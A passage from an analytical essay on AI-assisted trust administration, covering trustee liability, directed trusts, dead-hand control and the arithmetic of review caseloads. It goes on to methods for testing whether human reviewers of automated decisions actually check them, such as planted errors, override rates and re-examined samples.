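| Partner of human co-trustees | The program and the co-trustees together |
| Trust director (controls certain decisions in place of the trustee) or trust protector (usually a check on the trustee) | Depends on the powers and human oversight that the trust document sets out |
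| Main decision-maker, for example through an LLC | The program, with minimal human oversight |

As an adviser, the program would resemble a letter of wishes, the informal guidance many settlors leave for their trustees, except that the trustee could ask it questions. This is the safest version, but the program would still have a lot of influence if the trustee treated its answers as the grandmother's own words. Doctors with years of training abandoned correct answers because a program seemed to have a good source, and a trustee may find a dead woman's apparent wishes at least as persuasive.

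There is also no way to check the program fully. While the grandmother is alive, she can hold back some of her answers to the invented cases and see whether the program predicts them. After her death, nobody can find out whether it is still right about her or whether she would have changed her mind. Pulitzer gave his instruction to preserve *The World* before the paper began losing money, and the court had to work out what he would have wanted once it did. A program trained on his papers might well have repeated the original instruction.

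Murphy also warns that if a settlor keeps too much control through the program, the trust might count as part of their taxable estate or lose its protection against creditors. That gives settlors a practical reason to prefer the advisory version. A dispute involving the heirs could also expose the private messages used for training. According to McGuireWoods, Murphy and Hirsch leave open whether anyone should set up such a trust.

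They propose this for one family's trust at a time, but a manager who only carries out a program's directions has so little to do that the same person could manage thousands of these LLCs.

### Control that never runs out

In *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, Catanzaro (2024) fears that AI models trained on personal data will give the dead lasting control over property and heirs. The rule against perpetuities traditionally limited such "dead hand" control of property to about 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. Many American states have relaxed or abolished this rule. Catanzaro urges them to reconsider, because the reformers didn't anticipate a program that keeps applying a person's intentions after death. Catanzaro predicts a "techno-feudal Necrocracy", in which wealth stays concentrated and machines decide what happens to land.

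This is a dramatic forecast, and a written trust can already bind heirs for generations. A settlor-trained AI might even be more flexible. For example, it might have let the Buck trustees spend money in other counties.

But a document's instructions eventually run out and a living trustee has to decide, whereas a program can always produce an answer. If the grandmother's trust had no end date, Daniel's own granddaughter might ask the program in 2090 for money to train for a job that doesn't exist today. Her answer would come from a model of a woman who died long before she was born. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* points out that one generation used to have to stop making decisions so that the next could learn to make them. Murphy also worries that permanent control could stifle the independence of later generations.

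How serious this is depends mainly on how long the program keeps its authority and whether anyone alive can take it away. The grandmother could let the program advise for only ten years, or let Daniel replace it with a human trustee once he is an adult. Neither limit would require a new law, but a settlor who wants permanent control is unlikely to choose either.

### From 90 trusts to 5,000

A hypothetical example shows what happens when a program lets one officer take on many more trusts. Suppose a trust officer works 1,800 hours a year and each trust takes 20 hours. The officer can then handle 90 trusts.

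Now suppose a program does the routine work and proposes every decision, so the company gives the officer 5,000 trusts. Each trust needs 24 decisions a year, such as paying a bill, selling some shares or answering a request like Daniel's. If the officer has *H* hours a year for *N* trusts, with *d* decisions each, and checks a share *s* of those decisions, then:

minutes per checked decision = 60*H* / (*N* × *d* × *s*)

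| | Decisions the officer checks | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 90 trusts, every decision | 2,160 | 50 minutes |
| 5,000 trusts, every decision | 120,000 | 54 seconds |
| 5,000 trusts, only the 5% that the program flags | 6,000 | 18 minutes |

The 54 seconds is 45 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim, but it isn't long enough to find the education clause in a trust document, let alone phone Daniel. Family Wealth Report calls the human in the loop "a legal fiction" when an AI adjusts investments too fast for anyone to review the changes properly.

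Eighteen minutes is enough for a decent look at a simple request, but the officer now depends on the program to flag the right ones. If 2% of its outputs are wrong, it makes 2,400 errors a year. If it flags 60% of those, the officer never sees the other 960. In general:

unseen errors per year = *N* × *d* × *e* × (1 − *g*)

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *g* is the share of wrong outputs that the program flags. The 960 unseen errors amount to about one a year for every five trusts, or nearly six in a trust that lasts 30 years. The officer won't correct every flagged error either. An officer who catches half of the 1,440 flagged errors would fix 720, leaving 1,680 errors in total, including the 960 unseen ones.

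Running 5,000 trusts in the old way would take about 56 officers, and they would make mistakes too. If they were wrong 2% of the time, they would make 2,400 errors, and the single officer with the program would do better as long as that officer wrongly overrode fewer than 720 correct decisions. If the 56 officers were wrong only 1% of the time, they would make 1,200 errors, and the single officer with the program would do worse. Which arrangement is better depends on how often trustees and programs make mistakes in discretionary trusts, and there doesn't seem to be good evidence on that.

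The 18-minute figure also depends on the officer doing nothing else all year. The federal bureau expects about 150,000 calls and visits in 2027, or more than one for every three accounts. At that rate, 5,000 trusts would generate about 1,800 conversations a year, which would take a quarter of the officer's time at 15 minutes each. If the trustee is a bank that follows the FDIC's advice, somebody also has to review all 5,000 accounts once a year. An officer who did only that would have less than 22 minutes for each. The company could hire a call centre, but then Daniel would be explaining his plans to someone who has no say in the decision.

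### Cheaper trusts for smaller estates

The best argument for such a system is that many families can't afford a professional trustee. Mercer Capital's *Today’s Independent Trust Company* cites a typical fee of about 0.5% a year for basic services, which would be $2,000 for Daniel's trust. A trust of $60,000 would earn the trustee only $300.

The ABA Banking Journal (2016) put the median pay of American trust officers at about $64,000. If an officer handles 90 trusts, that is about $711 per trust, more than twice the fee from the $60,000 trust. Companies therefore charge a minimum fee. If the minimum were $3,000, the $60,000 trust would pay 5% a year and would probably shrink to nothing. CU Times' *Top 25 Institutions Hold 92% of Trust Assets* (2008) reported that small accounts were already paying higher rates.

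With 5,000 trusts per officer, the salary cost falls to about $13 a trust. The company would still have to pay for software, insurance and tax advice, but a $60,000 trust for a disabled relative might become affordable. Otherwise, the family may have to rely on a cousin who has never managed investments, or do without a trust. It is fairer to compare the service with those alternatives than with a professional who spends 20 hours a year on the trust.

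Lower costs don't guarantee lower fees, though. Mercer Capital observed that trust fees had been rising while the rest of the investment management industry was under pressure to cut fees. The settlor chooses the trustee, and a beneficiary who finds the fees too high may not be able to move the money elsewhere.

A program could also be more consistent. One officer might pay for a carpentry course while another refuses an almost identical request. This kind of inconsistency caused much of the damage that the weaker bail judges did. Trustees can also be lax. In Guernsey, the regulator asked 156 firms how they managed the assets of their three largest clients, and just under 60% required measurable objectives for the investments. A program could compare every portfolio with its target every day, including those of the smallest clients.

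*Trust Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that an AI should be able to serve as an acceptable trustee and rejects the view that discretionary trusts are unsuited to AI. But treating similar requests alike is good only if the settlors wanted the same thing. Daniel's grandmother may have thought carpentry was exactly the sort of education he needed, while another settlor who used the same wording may have meant only university.

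### One mistake in every trust

An officer who misreads a rule affects at most the 90 trusts they run, but a program that interprets "grandchildren" to exclude adopted children could wrongly refuse adopted grandchildren in all 5,000 trusts.

The average number of trusts affected can be the same in both cases. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that any given officer adopts some serious misreading, and a 2% chance that the program does. Either way, it affects 100 of the 5,000 trusts in an average year. But with the program, nothing happens in 49 years out of 50, and in the other year every trust is affected. If the officers' mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is:

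trusts affected = *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*)

Here *p* is the chance of a misreading and *K* is the number of separate decision-makers. The standard deviation is about 94 trusts with 56 officers and 700 with one program. Real officers use the same manuals and attend the same training, so their mistakes aren't fully independent and the actual gap is smaller.

The difference matters because somebody has to repay the losses. If the mistake costs each trust $20,000, a company could probably repay 100 trusts for $2 million. Repaying 5,000 would cost $100 million, which could bankrupt it. Australia's government could afford to refund about 381,000 people for a single bad averaging rule, but a small trust company can't draw on tax revenue.

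An error is also harder to notice when the program makes it in every file. An officer who compares Daniel's trust with ten similar ones will see that the program treats them all alike, and may take that as a sign that it is right. When 56 officers disagree about how to treat adopted grandchildren, someone will probably ask a lawyer eventually.

Trusts also differ in ways that a shared rule can miss. The OCC, an American bank regulator, notes that each trust must follow state trust law, so an interpretation that is correct for one family's trust may be wrong for a trust in another state.

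The same error could also spread between companies. Cerulli's *77% of Bank Advisors Plan to Incorporate AI into Their Practice* reports that smaller banks struggle to make large investments in technology and recommends that they consider AI tools from outside suppliers. If 200 small trustees buy the same program, a family that moves its trust from one to another for a second opinion may get the same answer.

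Long before AI, a single trustee could neglect many trusts at once. The National Credit Union Administration, an American regulator, sued a Deutsche Bank company that was trustee of 121 mortgage trusts with an original face value of about $140 billion. According to Orrick, the regulator alleged that the bank had failed to review and monitor the loans properly. Mortgage trusts are an imperfect comparison, because their trustees usually do much less than Daniel's does. In *Royal Park Investments SA/NA v. HSBC Bank USA National Association*, the court described HSBC's duties under similar agreements as limited and contractual.

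Shared errors are at least easier to correct once somebody finds them. The company can fix the rule, search all 5,000 trusts for adopted grandchildren and pay those it refused. With 56 officers, it would have to check each one's files to find out who had made the mistake.

Even if the company trained a separate AI on each settlor, so that the grandmother's program learned from her emails and nobody else's, the programs would probably run on the same few underlying models. A weakness in one of those models, such as a tendency to misread tax rules, could still affect thousands of trusts. The company would also have to test 5,000 differently trained programs instead of one.

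## Who answers to the beneficiaries when the trustee did not check

Suppose Daniel's trust company receives a $40,000 invoice from a flying school that doesn't exist. Daniel has no interest in learning to fly. The company's payment program classifies the invoice as education and recommends paying it. The trust officer approves it in a batch of 200 payments without opening any of them, and a fraudster disappears with the money. A phone call to Daniel would have prevented the loss.

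Under traditional trust law, the company has to put the money back. In *Eaves v Hickson* (1861), English trustees relied on a forged marriage certificate and paid a trust fund to the wrong people. The court still made the trustees liable for whatever the recipients and the forger failed to repay. So the company has a weak defence if it argues that the program is usually right or that the invoice looked genuine. Daniel's position is worse if the trust document excuses the trustee's mistakes or gives the decision to somebody else.

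### What the trustee owed Daniel

A trustee has to be prudent. England's Trustee Act 2000 requires trustees to use "such care and skill as is reasonable in the circumstances" when they invest or appoint agents, and older cases set a similar standard for the rest of their work. Brown, in *AI and trusteeship*, notes that courts expect more of a professional trustee than of an amateur. In the US, most states have adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law on how trustees invest. A professional trustee company would struggle to convince a court in either country that paying out $40,000 without reading the invoice was prudent.

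Trustees also owe loyalty, so they must not profit from their position or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiary's. In Brown's example, an AI recommends investing in a company in which the trustee owns shares, and the trustee is fully responsible even if the AI doesn't flag the conflict. The officer who approved the invoice was careless rather than disloyal, but someone who approves everything without reading it would also miss a conflict of interest.

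A trustee who has discretion must use it. In *Turner v Turner*, an English case from the 1980s, the trustees were relatives of the settlor who signed whatever he put in front of them, without realising that they had anything to decide. The High Court held that the transfers they had signed were invalid. By that standard, approving a payment without reading it can be a breach even if the payment is sensible. If Daniel's carpentry course had been in the same batch, nobody at the company would have considered whether it was a good use of his money, though he would be unlikely to complain.

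Trustees who hand work to others must choose them carefully and monitor what they do. If they do this properly, they usually aren't liable for those people's mistakes, so a trust company has a good reason to argue that it delegated the work to its program.

### Whether a program can be the trustee's agent

Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act lets a trustee delegate investment and management to an agent. The trustee must take reasonable care in choosing the agent, setting the terms of the job and periodically reviewing the agent's work. The English rules are similar. Brown explains in *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees* that trustees may authorise "any person" to carry out the functions that the Trustee Act lets them delegate. They must keep the arrangement under review, and they aren't liable for the agent's failures if they took proper care.

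In *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, Palkowski argues that an AI can probably be an agent under the American act. The act doesn't define the word, and courts have looked at how carefully the trustee chose and supervised the agent, not at the agent's credentials. Palkowski found no state or federal statute that rules out an AI. The trustee would have to examine the program's track record and data, decide which investments it may make, and keep checking its results, including after software updates, rather than rely on it passively.

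The act also requires the agent to take reasonable care, which gives the beneficiary someone else to sue. Suppose the trustee carefully chooses and supervises an investment manager, who then carelessly loses $100,000 of Daniel's money. Daniel can't recover it from the trustee, but he may have a claim against the manager. But if the manager is a program, Daniel has no claim against either the trustee or the program. A program has no money, and Hull & Hull's *Robo-Executor* notes that under Ontario law it can't assume liability or give evidence under oath.

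It makes more sense to treat the company that runs the program as the agent, or to treat the program as a tool and its decisions as the trustee's own. Brown prefers the second view, because the law assumes an agent is a legal person who can bear responsibility. Palkowski takes a similar view, describing AI as a tool that leaves the trustee with ultimate responsibility.

Many trustees will hire a human investment manager who uses AI. Tracz (2026) argues in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule* that a trustee needs to know about the AI use and examine it during the periodic review. A trustee who never asks how the manager picks investments would fail this modest requirement.

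None of these arguments would help the company that paid the fake invoice. O'Brien notes in *Law Firms as Trust Directors* that trustees generally can't delegate discretionary decisions about payments to beneficiaries. The English act also does not let trustees of private trusts delegate such decisions to an agent. In law, paying the flying school was the trust company's decision, even though the program made it in practice.

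### Could an AI be the trustee?

According to Brown, Anselmo Reyes accepts AI trustees even for discretionary trusts in *Trust Law and AI*, and expects them to be cheaper and more consistent than people. Human "protectors" would assist them, and contracts would provide a remedy for programming errors. Brown rejects this and would limit AI to operational work, such as keeping accounts and calculating what each beneficiary is due.

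Brown argues that discretion needs human judgment. One example is a 1987 English case about an estate that held 999 of the 1,000 shares in a hotel company. One man was entitled to 46/80 of the estate's shares and asked the trustees to transfer them to him. That would have given him control of the company. Because a controlling stake is worth more per share than a minority one, he would have received more than 46/80 of the value. The court decided that the trustees should sell the shares on the open market instead.

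Brown's claim that decisions like this are beyond current AI is doubtful. A good AI model can explain why a controlling stake is worth more, and would probably suggest a sale. It may be harder for a program to judge whether Daniel is serious about carpentry, but an argument based on what AI can't do will get weaker as AI improves.

Brown's point about accountability is stronger. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't own Daniel's $400,000 or repay the $40,000. Reyes's proposals would only partly solve this. A contract might let someone recover the money from the software company, but it might also cap the company's liability at a year's fees. A human protector with no more time than the trust officer would be no better at spotting a fake invoice. Lawmakers could require AI trustees to carry insurance, which would settle who pays Daniel but not who has to explain the decision to him.

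### A trust in which nobody is responsible

The trustee can't delegate the decisions about Daniel's payments, but his grandmother can assign them to someone else in the trust document. In a directed trust, a trust director controls certain decisions and the trustee carries them out. Trustees charge much less for this role. O'Brien cites a Delaware case in which a large wealth manager offered to serve as a full trustee for $62,500 a year or as a directed trustee for $10,000.

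In *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, Erskine (2026) describes a directed trust that leaves nobody responsible. The director has none of the fiduciary duties of care and loyalty that a trustee normally owes, and lets an AI manage the investments without reviewing its decisions. The trustee isn't liable because it followed the director's instructions. The beneficiaries can't complain because they don't know the trust exists. Erskine calls this "entirely permissible under current law in several jurisdictions" and names Delaware, South Dakota and Tennessee among the states that have weakened beneficiaries' protection to attract trust business.

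Other trust lawyers share some of this concern. A speaker in ACTEC Foundation's *Directed Trusts Laws and Related Uniformed Acts* also asks whom a beneficiary can sue if the director isn't a fiduciary and the law excuses the trustee. But the answer depends on the state:

| | Delaware | South Dakota | States with the Uniform Directed Trust Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the director have no fiduciary duties? | Yes, if the trust document provides for it | Only if someone else with authority over the decision is a fiduciary | No, though the document can reduce them as far as it could reduce a trustee's |
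| When is a trustee liable for following the director? | Only for wilful misconduct | Not for losses caused by following the director, even if the director breaches a duty | Only for wilful misconduct |
| Can the trust keep beneficiaries uninformed? | For a period of time | Indefinitely | Depends on the state's other trust laws |

The Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* come closest to Erskine's scenario. Under them, a trust director is a fiduciary unless the trust document says otherwise. The trustee doesn't have to monitor the director, or warn Daniel that it would have decided differently. It is liable only for wilful misconduct, which requires "malicious conduct or conduct designed to defraud or seek an unconscionable advantage". Suppose Daniel's director is a consultancy that the trust document exempts from fiduciary duties. It approves the flying school's invoice unread, and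 the trustee pays as instructed. Neither acted maliciously, so Daniel may be unable to recover the money from either.

A Delaware court applied this protection in *Duemler v. Wilmington Trust* (2004), which Northern Trust's *Allocating Fiduciary Responsibility* describes. An investment adviser who was also a beneficiary sued the trustee over losses from her own decision about some securities, and lost. The case was easy because the decision was hers. A beneficiary who had no say in the decision would get more sympathy, but the statute protects the trustee in the same way.

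In South Dakota, Erskine's trust would not work as described. *Directed Trusts*, in the South Dakota Codified Laws, requires at least one person with authority over an investment or a payment to be a fiduciary, so somebody still owes the beneficiaries a duty. But it may be hard to hold the trustee liable, because anyone suing it for following directions needs "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

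South Dakota's law on silent trusts, whose beneficiaries don't know the trust exists, is even more permissive than Erskine suggests. *Notice to qualified beneficiaries of existence of trust*, in the South Dakota Codified Laws, lets a trust withhold information indefinitely. The instruction to withhold it needn't be in the trust document, because the director can send it to the trustee in writing later. A director who had left the decisions to a program could therefore also stop the trustee from telling the beneficiaries about the trust. Doing this to hide a mistake would be a breach of duty, but the beneficiaries would be unlikely to find out.

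Delaware allows a trust to keep a beneficiary uninformed only for a period, such as until the beneficiary reaches a certain age, but sets no maximum. During that time, a designated representative can normally sue on the beneficiary's behalf, but the trust document doesn't have to provide for one. Having one can also hurt the beneficiary, because a report sent to the representative can start the time limit for suing.

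Erskine is right that Tennessee doesn't make good faith a mandatory duty for every trust. The Tennessee Code's *Default and mandatory rules* (2019) don't include a duty to inform beneficiaries either. But Erskine omits a limit on exculpation clauses, which free a trustee from liability for some kinds of misconduct. Under the Tennessee Code's *Exculpation of trustee* (2026), these clauses can't excuse bad faith or "reckless indifference" to the beneficiaries' interests. A court might well decide that approving 200 payments without opening them was reckless.

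In Delaware, a clause in a trust document can excuse recklessness. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *Armitage v Nurse* (1997) that a clause can excuse even gross negligence if the trustee was honest. Tennessee's limit on such clauses may not protect beneficiaries from a careless trust director, because it mentions only trustees. O'Brien quotes a commentator who, citing Tennessee's code, writes that a trust document can excuse an adviser completely, even for bad faith.

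Erskine also leaves out the main protection in the Uniform Directed Trust Act. *Duty and liability of trust director*, a section of the Colorado Revised Statutes that follows the act, gives a director the same duties and liability as a trustee in the same position. In a state with this rule, the consultancy that approved the invoice unread would answer to Daniel much as a trustee would. O'Brien counts 20 jurisdictions that have adopted the act, while Erskine counts 47 states that allow directed trusts. Many states therefore have other rules.

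Erskine's trust doesn't strictly fit Delaware's law, which doesn't allow a trust to keep beneficiaries uninformed permanently, or South Dakota's, which requires a fiduciary director. But a Delaware trust that kept its beneficiaries uninformed for 60 years would be similar enough to leave most of them without a remedy.

The gap can exist without AI, since a director could approve a human assistant's proposals unread. AI makes this more tempting because a program can produce thousands of plausible proposals at almost no cost. Erskine also argues that automation bias gets worse when reviewers face no consequences for failing to check. This fits the evidence that the bias varies with how accountable people are, but Erskine cites no experiment with trustees.

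### Why a good claim may never reach a court

Even if the law is on Daniel's side, he first has to find out about the payment. An annual statement might list it only as "education, $40,000", and if this is a silent trust, he won't get a statement. A wrongly refused request is harder to spot in the accounts because there is no payment to list.

Daniel may then want to know why the company paid. In England, trustees must provide accounts, but Brown notes that they needn't disclose their reasons for a discretionary decision. This spares a conscientious trustee arguments with the family, but it also protects a trustee who had no reasons. A lawsuit may force the company to hand over more records, but Daniel has to decide whether to sue before seeing them.

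Daniel may only need to show that the money went to a stranger, but if the trust has an exculpation clause, he also has to show how the mistake happened. An officer who believed the invoice after reading it made an honest mistake, while one who never opened it may have been recklessly indifferent. Because the invoice and the payment look the same in both cases, the best evidence would be a log showing that the officer approved 200 payments in a minute, and the company controls that log.

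Courts can also be reluctant to find serious misconduct. O'Brien cites *Redlin v. First Interstate Bank* (2024), in which a trustee relied on a trust director and left $3 million in a money market account instead of investing it more aggressively. South Dakota's Supreme Court held that this was neither gross negligence nor bad faith.

Suing may also cost more than it is worth. If Daniel has a 50% chance of recovering $40,000 and has to pay his lawyer himself, suing makes financial sense only if it costs him less than $20,000. The trust document may let the trustee take its legal costs out of the trust, so Daniel would pay for both sides. In Delaware, the document can't allow this if the trustee committed wilful misconduct, but Daniel would have to prove that first.

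These obstacles also affect how much checking the trustee does. Let *e* be the share of payments that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, *L* the average loss from a wrong payment, and *q* the share of losses that the trustee eventually has to repay. Then, for each payment:

value of checking to the beneficiaries = *e* × *c* × *L*

value of checking to the trustee = *q* × *e* × *c* × *L*

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the average loss is $40,000, and a reviewer would catch half of the errors. Checking a payment is then worth an average of $20 to the beneficiaries. If the check takes $12 of an officer's time, the company should do it. But if the company has to repay only a tenth of the losses, checking is worth $2 to it, so it comes out $10 ahead by approving the payment unread. If an exculpation clause covers every such mistake, checking benefits the company only by protecting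 its reputation and satisfying regulators.

### When a powerless signatory takes the blame

A person who had little control can also end up taking all the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system's reputation. The captain of the John McCain, whom the Navy charged with homicide after the collision, may have been in this position.

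Because the trustee is a company, Daniel would normally sue it and not the trust officer who approved the fake invoice. But the company may require staff to read every invoice while giving them a caseload that leaves less than a minute for each decision. It could then fire the officer for breaking the rule and keep the same caseload.

Brown's view that the trustee answers for whatever the AI does gives Daniel someone to sue. This is fair to a trust company that chose the program and decided how many payments each officer would handle. It is harsher on an uncle who serves as trustee and uses software his bank recommended, although English courts expect less of an amateur. The manager of a company that must follow an AI trained by the settlor would have even less control.

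The best argument for protecting directed trustees is that it seems unfair to make them pay for decisions they had to carry out. The Uniform Directed Trust Act deals with this by making the person who holds a power primarily responsible for how they use it. Delaware lets a settlor relieve the trustee of responsibility without making the director responsible instead.

Responsibility could also pass to the companies behind the software. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks proposes imposing fiduciary duties on a company that deploys an AI. The duties would be limited to what the system took on, and the company couldn't disclaim them in its standard terms. This could help Daniel if a program had offered to manage his education payments and he had relied on it. It would probably help him less if only the trust officer used the program.

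Britain has already shifted responsibility in this way for self-driving cars. Brown notes that under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, insurers, software developers and manufacturers are responsible for accidents while the car is driving itself, not drivers. Trustees have no equivalent protection, so an uncle who had to repay Daniel's $40,000 might recover from the software company only what his contract with it allowed.

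## How to test whether a reviewer is still reviewing

An employer doesn't need a lawsuit like Daniel's to find out whether its reviewers open the files. It can look at how long they take and how often they override the program. It can also plant errors to see whether the reviewers notice, or have someone else redo a sample of their approvals. Review times and override rates take little work to measure because the software usually records them, but they are also the easiest to fake.

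### Time per decision

Review time works best as a lower limit. If a benefit claim takes at least three minutes to read, a reviewer who approved it after ten seconds didn't read it. But having the claim open for ten minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, because they may have been doing something else.

The limit depends on the task. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI that writes and tests software, proposes comparing the median review time with the time available for each decision.

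Average review time can be misleading. A reviewer who spends five seconds each on 90 files and 20 minutes each on the other ten averages about two minutes a file, but the median is five seconds. This could be good practice if those ten files were the doubtful ones, so the employer also needs to know which files got the longer reviews.

Once reviewers know that a manager is timing them, they can leave files open while they do something else. A record of which documents they opened is a little harder to fake, although they can click through documents without reading them.

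### Override rates and long runs of approvals

As with RisCanvi in Catalonia, an override rate means little without the program's error rate. The EDPS cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the program's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could be correcting all of its mistakes or very few, depending on how often it is wrong.

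Suppose an office knows that 3% of its program's outputs are wrong, and expects a reviewer to catch half of those. The reviewer should then override at least 1.5% of outputs. If *e* is the program's error rate and *c* the catch rate, then:

chance of *n* approvals in a row = (1 − *ec*)ⁿ

| Approvals in a row | Chance if the reviewer catches half of the errors |
|---|---|
| 50 | 47% |
| 100 | 22% |
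| 200 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A run of more than 200 approvals is therefore evidence that the reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors, and perhaps none. This threshold is lenient because the formula ignores wrongful overrides, which would also interrupt a run.

The office has to choose the 200 files in advance, though. A reviewer who handles 5,000 files a year and catches half of the errors will have three or four runs of at least 200 approvals by chance. A run found by searching the year's log would have to be about 480 files long to be as surprising as 200 straight approvals in files chosen in advance. With a year of records, counting overrides is a better test. This reviewer should have about 75, and one with only 30 is almost certainly catching less than half of the errors. The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly. If they come in batches, for example after a change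 in the benefit rules, long runs of correct outputs are normal.

Ghanem writes that someone who never overrides a program with known errors isn't reviewing, whatever the official procedure is. That is true over a thousand files but unfair over 50, because a reviewer who catches half the errors still has a 47% chance of finding none in that many files.

Reviewers can easily game a target for overrides. A reviewer who has to override 15 outputs in every thousand could pick 15 at random. That would meet the target, but 14 or 15 of those outputs would probably have been correct. The office therefore has to check whether the overrides were right.

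### Planted errors

Airports test screeners more directly. The EDPS describes software called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one. A benefit office could similarly give reviewers invented claims that the program appears to have judged wrongly, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on them.

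If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate probably lies between about 50% and 70%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the share caught and *n* is the number planted. With 12 caught out of 20, the interval would run from about 39% to 81%, too wide to be much use. Even with 100 planted errors a year, an office can't reliably tell whether a reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 60% to 50%. An office that wants a margin of five points either way needs to plant about 370 errors.

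The share of planted errors that reviewers catch helps an office tell whether it has a good program or inattentive reviewers, which it can't tell from its corrections alone. Suppose reviewers correct five outputs in every thousand. If they catch 60% of planted errors, the program probably makes about eight errors per thousand, and about three get through. If the catch rate is between 50% and 70%, two to five get through.

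This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A claim with an impossible date of birth is much easier to catch than a plausible mismatch in payroll figures. Ghanem has a measure for this gap, designed for one program checking another's code but also usable for people:

*ρ* = share of the program's own errors that the reviewer misses / share of planted errors that the reviewer misses

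The ratio *ρ* is the share of the program's own errors that a reviewer misses, divided by the share of planted errors the reviewer misses. If *ρ* is 1, the two kinds of error are equally hard to catch. If a reviewer misses 40% of the planted errors but 80% of the program's own, *ρ* is 2, and the reviewer catches only 20% of the program's errors, not the 60% measured with planted ones. Calculating *ρ* requires real errors that somebody else has found, for instance through appeals. An office that has a collection of these could change the names in the cases and plant them.

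A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so the test also needs files in which the program is right. Reviewers may warn each other about planted files or learn to recognize them, so Ghanem recommends keeping test sets secret and rotating them. Managers can also cheat by planting obvious errors to make their department look careful.

At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 100 files with planted errors takes about 33 hours, plus the time needed to invent the errors. Some of that time is useful in itself, because regular planted errors give reviewers a reason to stay alert. A single announced test week would mostly measure how well reviewers check when they know they are being watched.

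### Re-examining approvals

Having a second person redo a random sample of approvals can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The second person should decide without seeing the first decision or the program's output, so that neither one leads them to the same mistake.

Re-examining a sample of approvals requires many files when errors are rare. If the program is wrong 3% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of the errors leaves errors in about 1.5% of approvals, compared with 3% for a reviewer who catches none. In a sample of 300 approvals, that is four or five errors compared with nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000, it is about 15 compared with 30, which is much clearer. But re-examining 1,000 files at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, ten times as long as the test with planted errors.

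The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the program is unsure. This finds more errors per hour, but the office must adjust for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate. The EDPS also warns that sampling after the event may come too late for the person harmed and does not help people whose files nobody picks.

Someone outside the department should draw the sample, because a department that chooses its own can pick the tidy files. The second person can also be wrong, so a third may have to settle disagreements. A sample of only approvals won't reveal wrongful overrides.

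### Deciding before seeing the output

If these tests show that reviewers are checking less, an employer can require them to record their own decision before they see the program's. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design made people rely less on wrong advice, but treats the effect of deciding first on reviewers' independence as a hypothesis to test.

The medical trials are less encouraging. All the doctors who used CORA answered first, but in 17 of 48 cases they still replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did about as well overall as those who formed their own first, and did better on the final diagnosis. Deciding first gives people an opinion to defend, but they may still abandon it when it is right.

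Having reviewers record a decision before they see the system's output lets an employer see how often they change their minds afterward and, once the right answer is known, whether they were right to. Reviewers can defeat this by entering "approve" as their first decision on every file.

Reviewers take much longer when they have to decide each claim before seeing the program's answer. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 20 minutes and checking the program's answer takes five, 1,000 claims take 333 hours instead of 83. Doing this for a random 5% of claims would add only 12.5 hours. It wouldn't protect the other 95% from the program's influence, but the employer would still find out how easily the program sways its reviewers.

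### Smaller caseloads

A cap on caseload is the obvious remedy for reviewers who don't have time to read, such as an officer with thousands of trusts. The EDPS recommends enough time for review but doesn't give a number, and no good experiment seems to have tested a particular cap.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what too high a caseload feels like. In its workshops, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better screens and didn't compare caseloads, so they don't show how many more errors people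 would catch with more time.

The number of reviewers a cap requires is easy to calculate. If a file takes ten minutes and a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the cap is 36 files a day. An office with 360 files a day needs ten reviewers. A cap gives reviewers time to check the program, but those who trust it may not use the time that way.

### Sorting cases by risk

An employer can direct reviewers to the cases where they are most likely to find something, instead of giving every case more time. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supported leaving cases where the AI was confident to the AI. Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening tested a more cautious version of this approach on patients.

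Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists looked at each image before seeing the AI's marks on suspicious areas, but they knew the risk score from the start, so they weren't judging independently of the AI. The second radiologist could also see the first one's verdict.

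The final results came out in January 2026, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The readings per woman in this table are from the earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered the first 80,000 women:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per woman | 1.16 | 2.08 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
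| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive cancers diagnosed between screenings | 75 | 89 |

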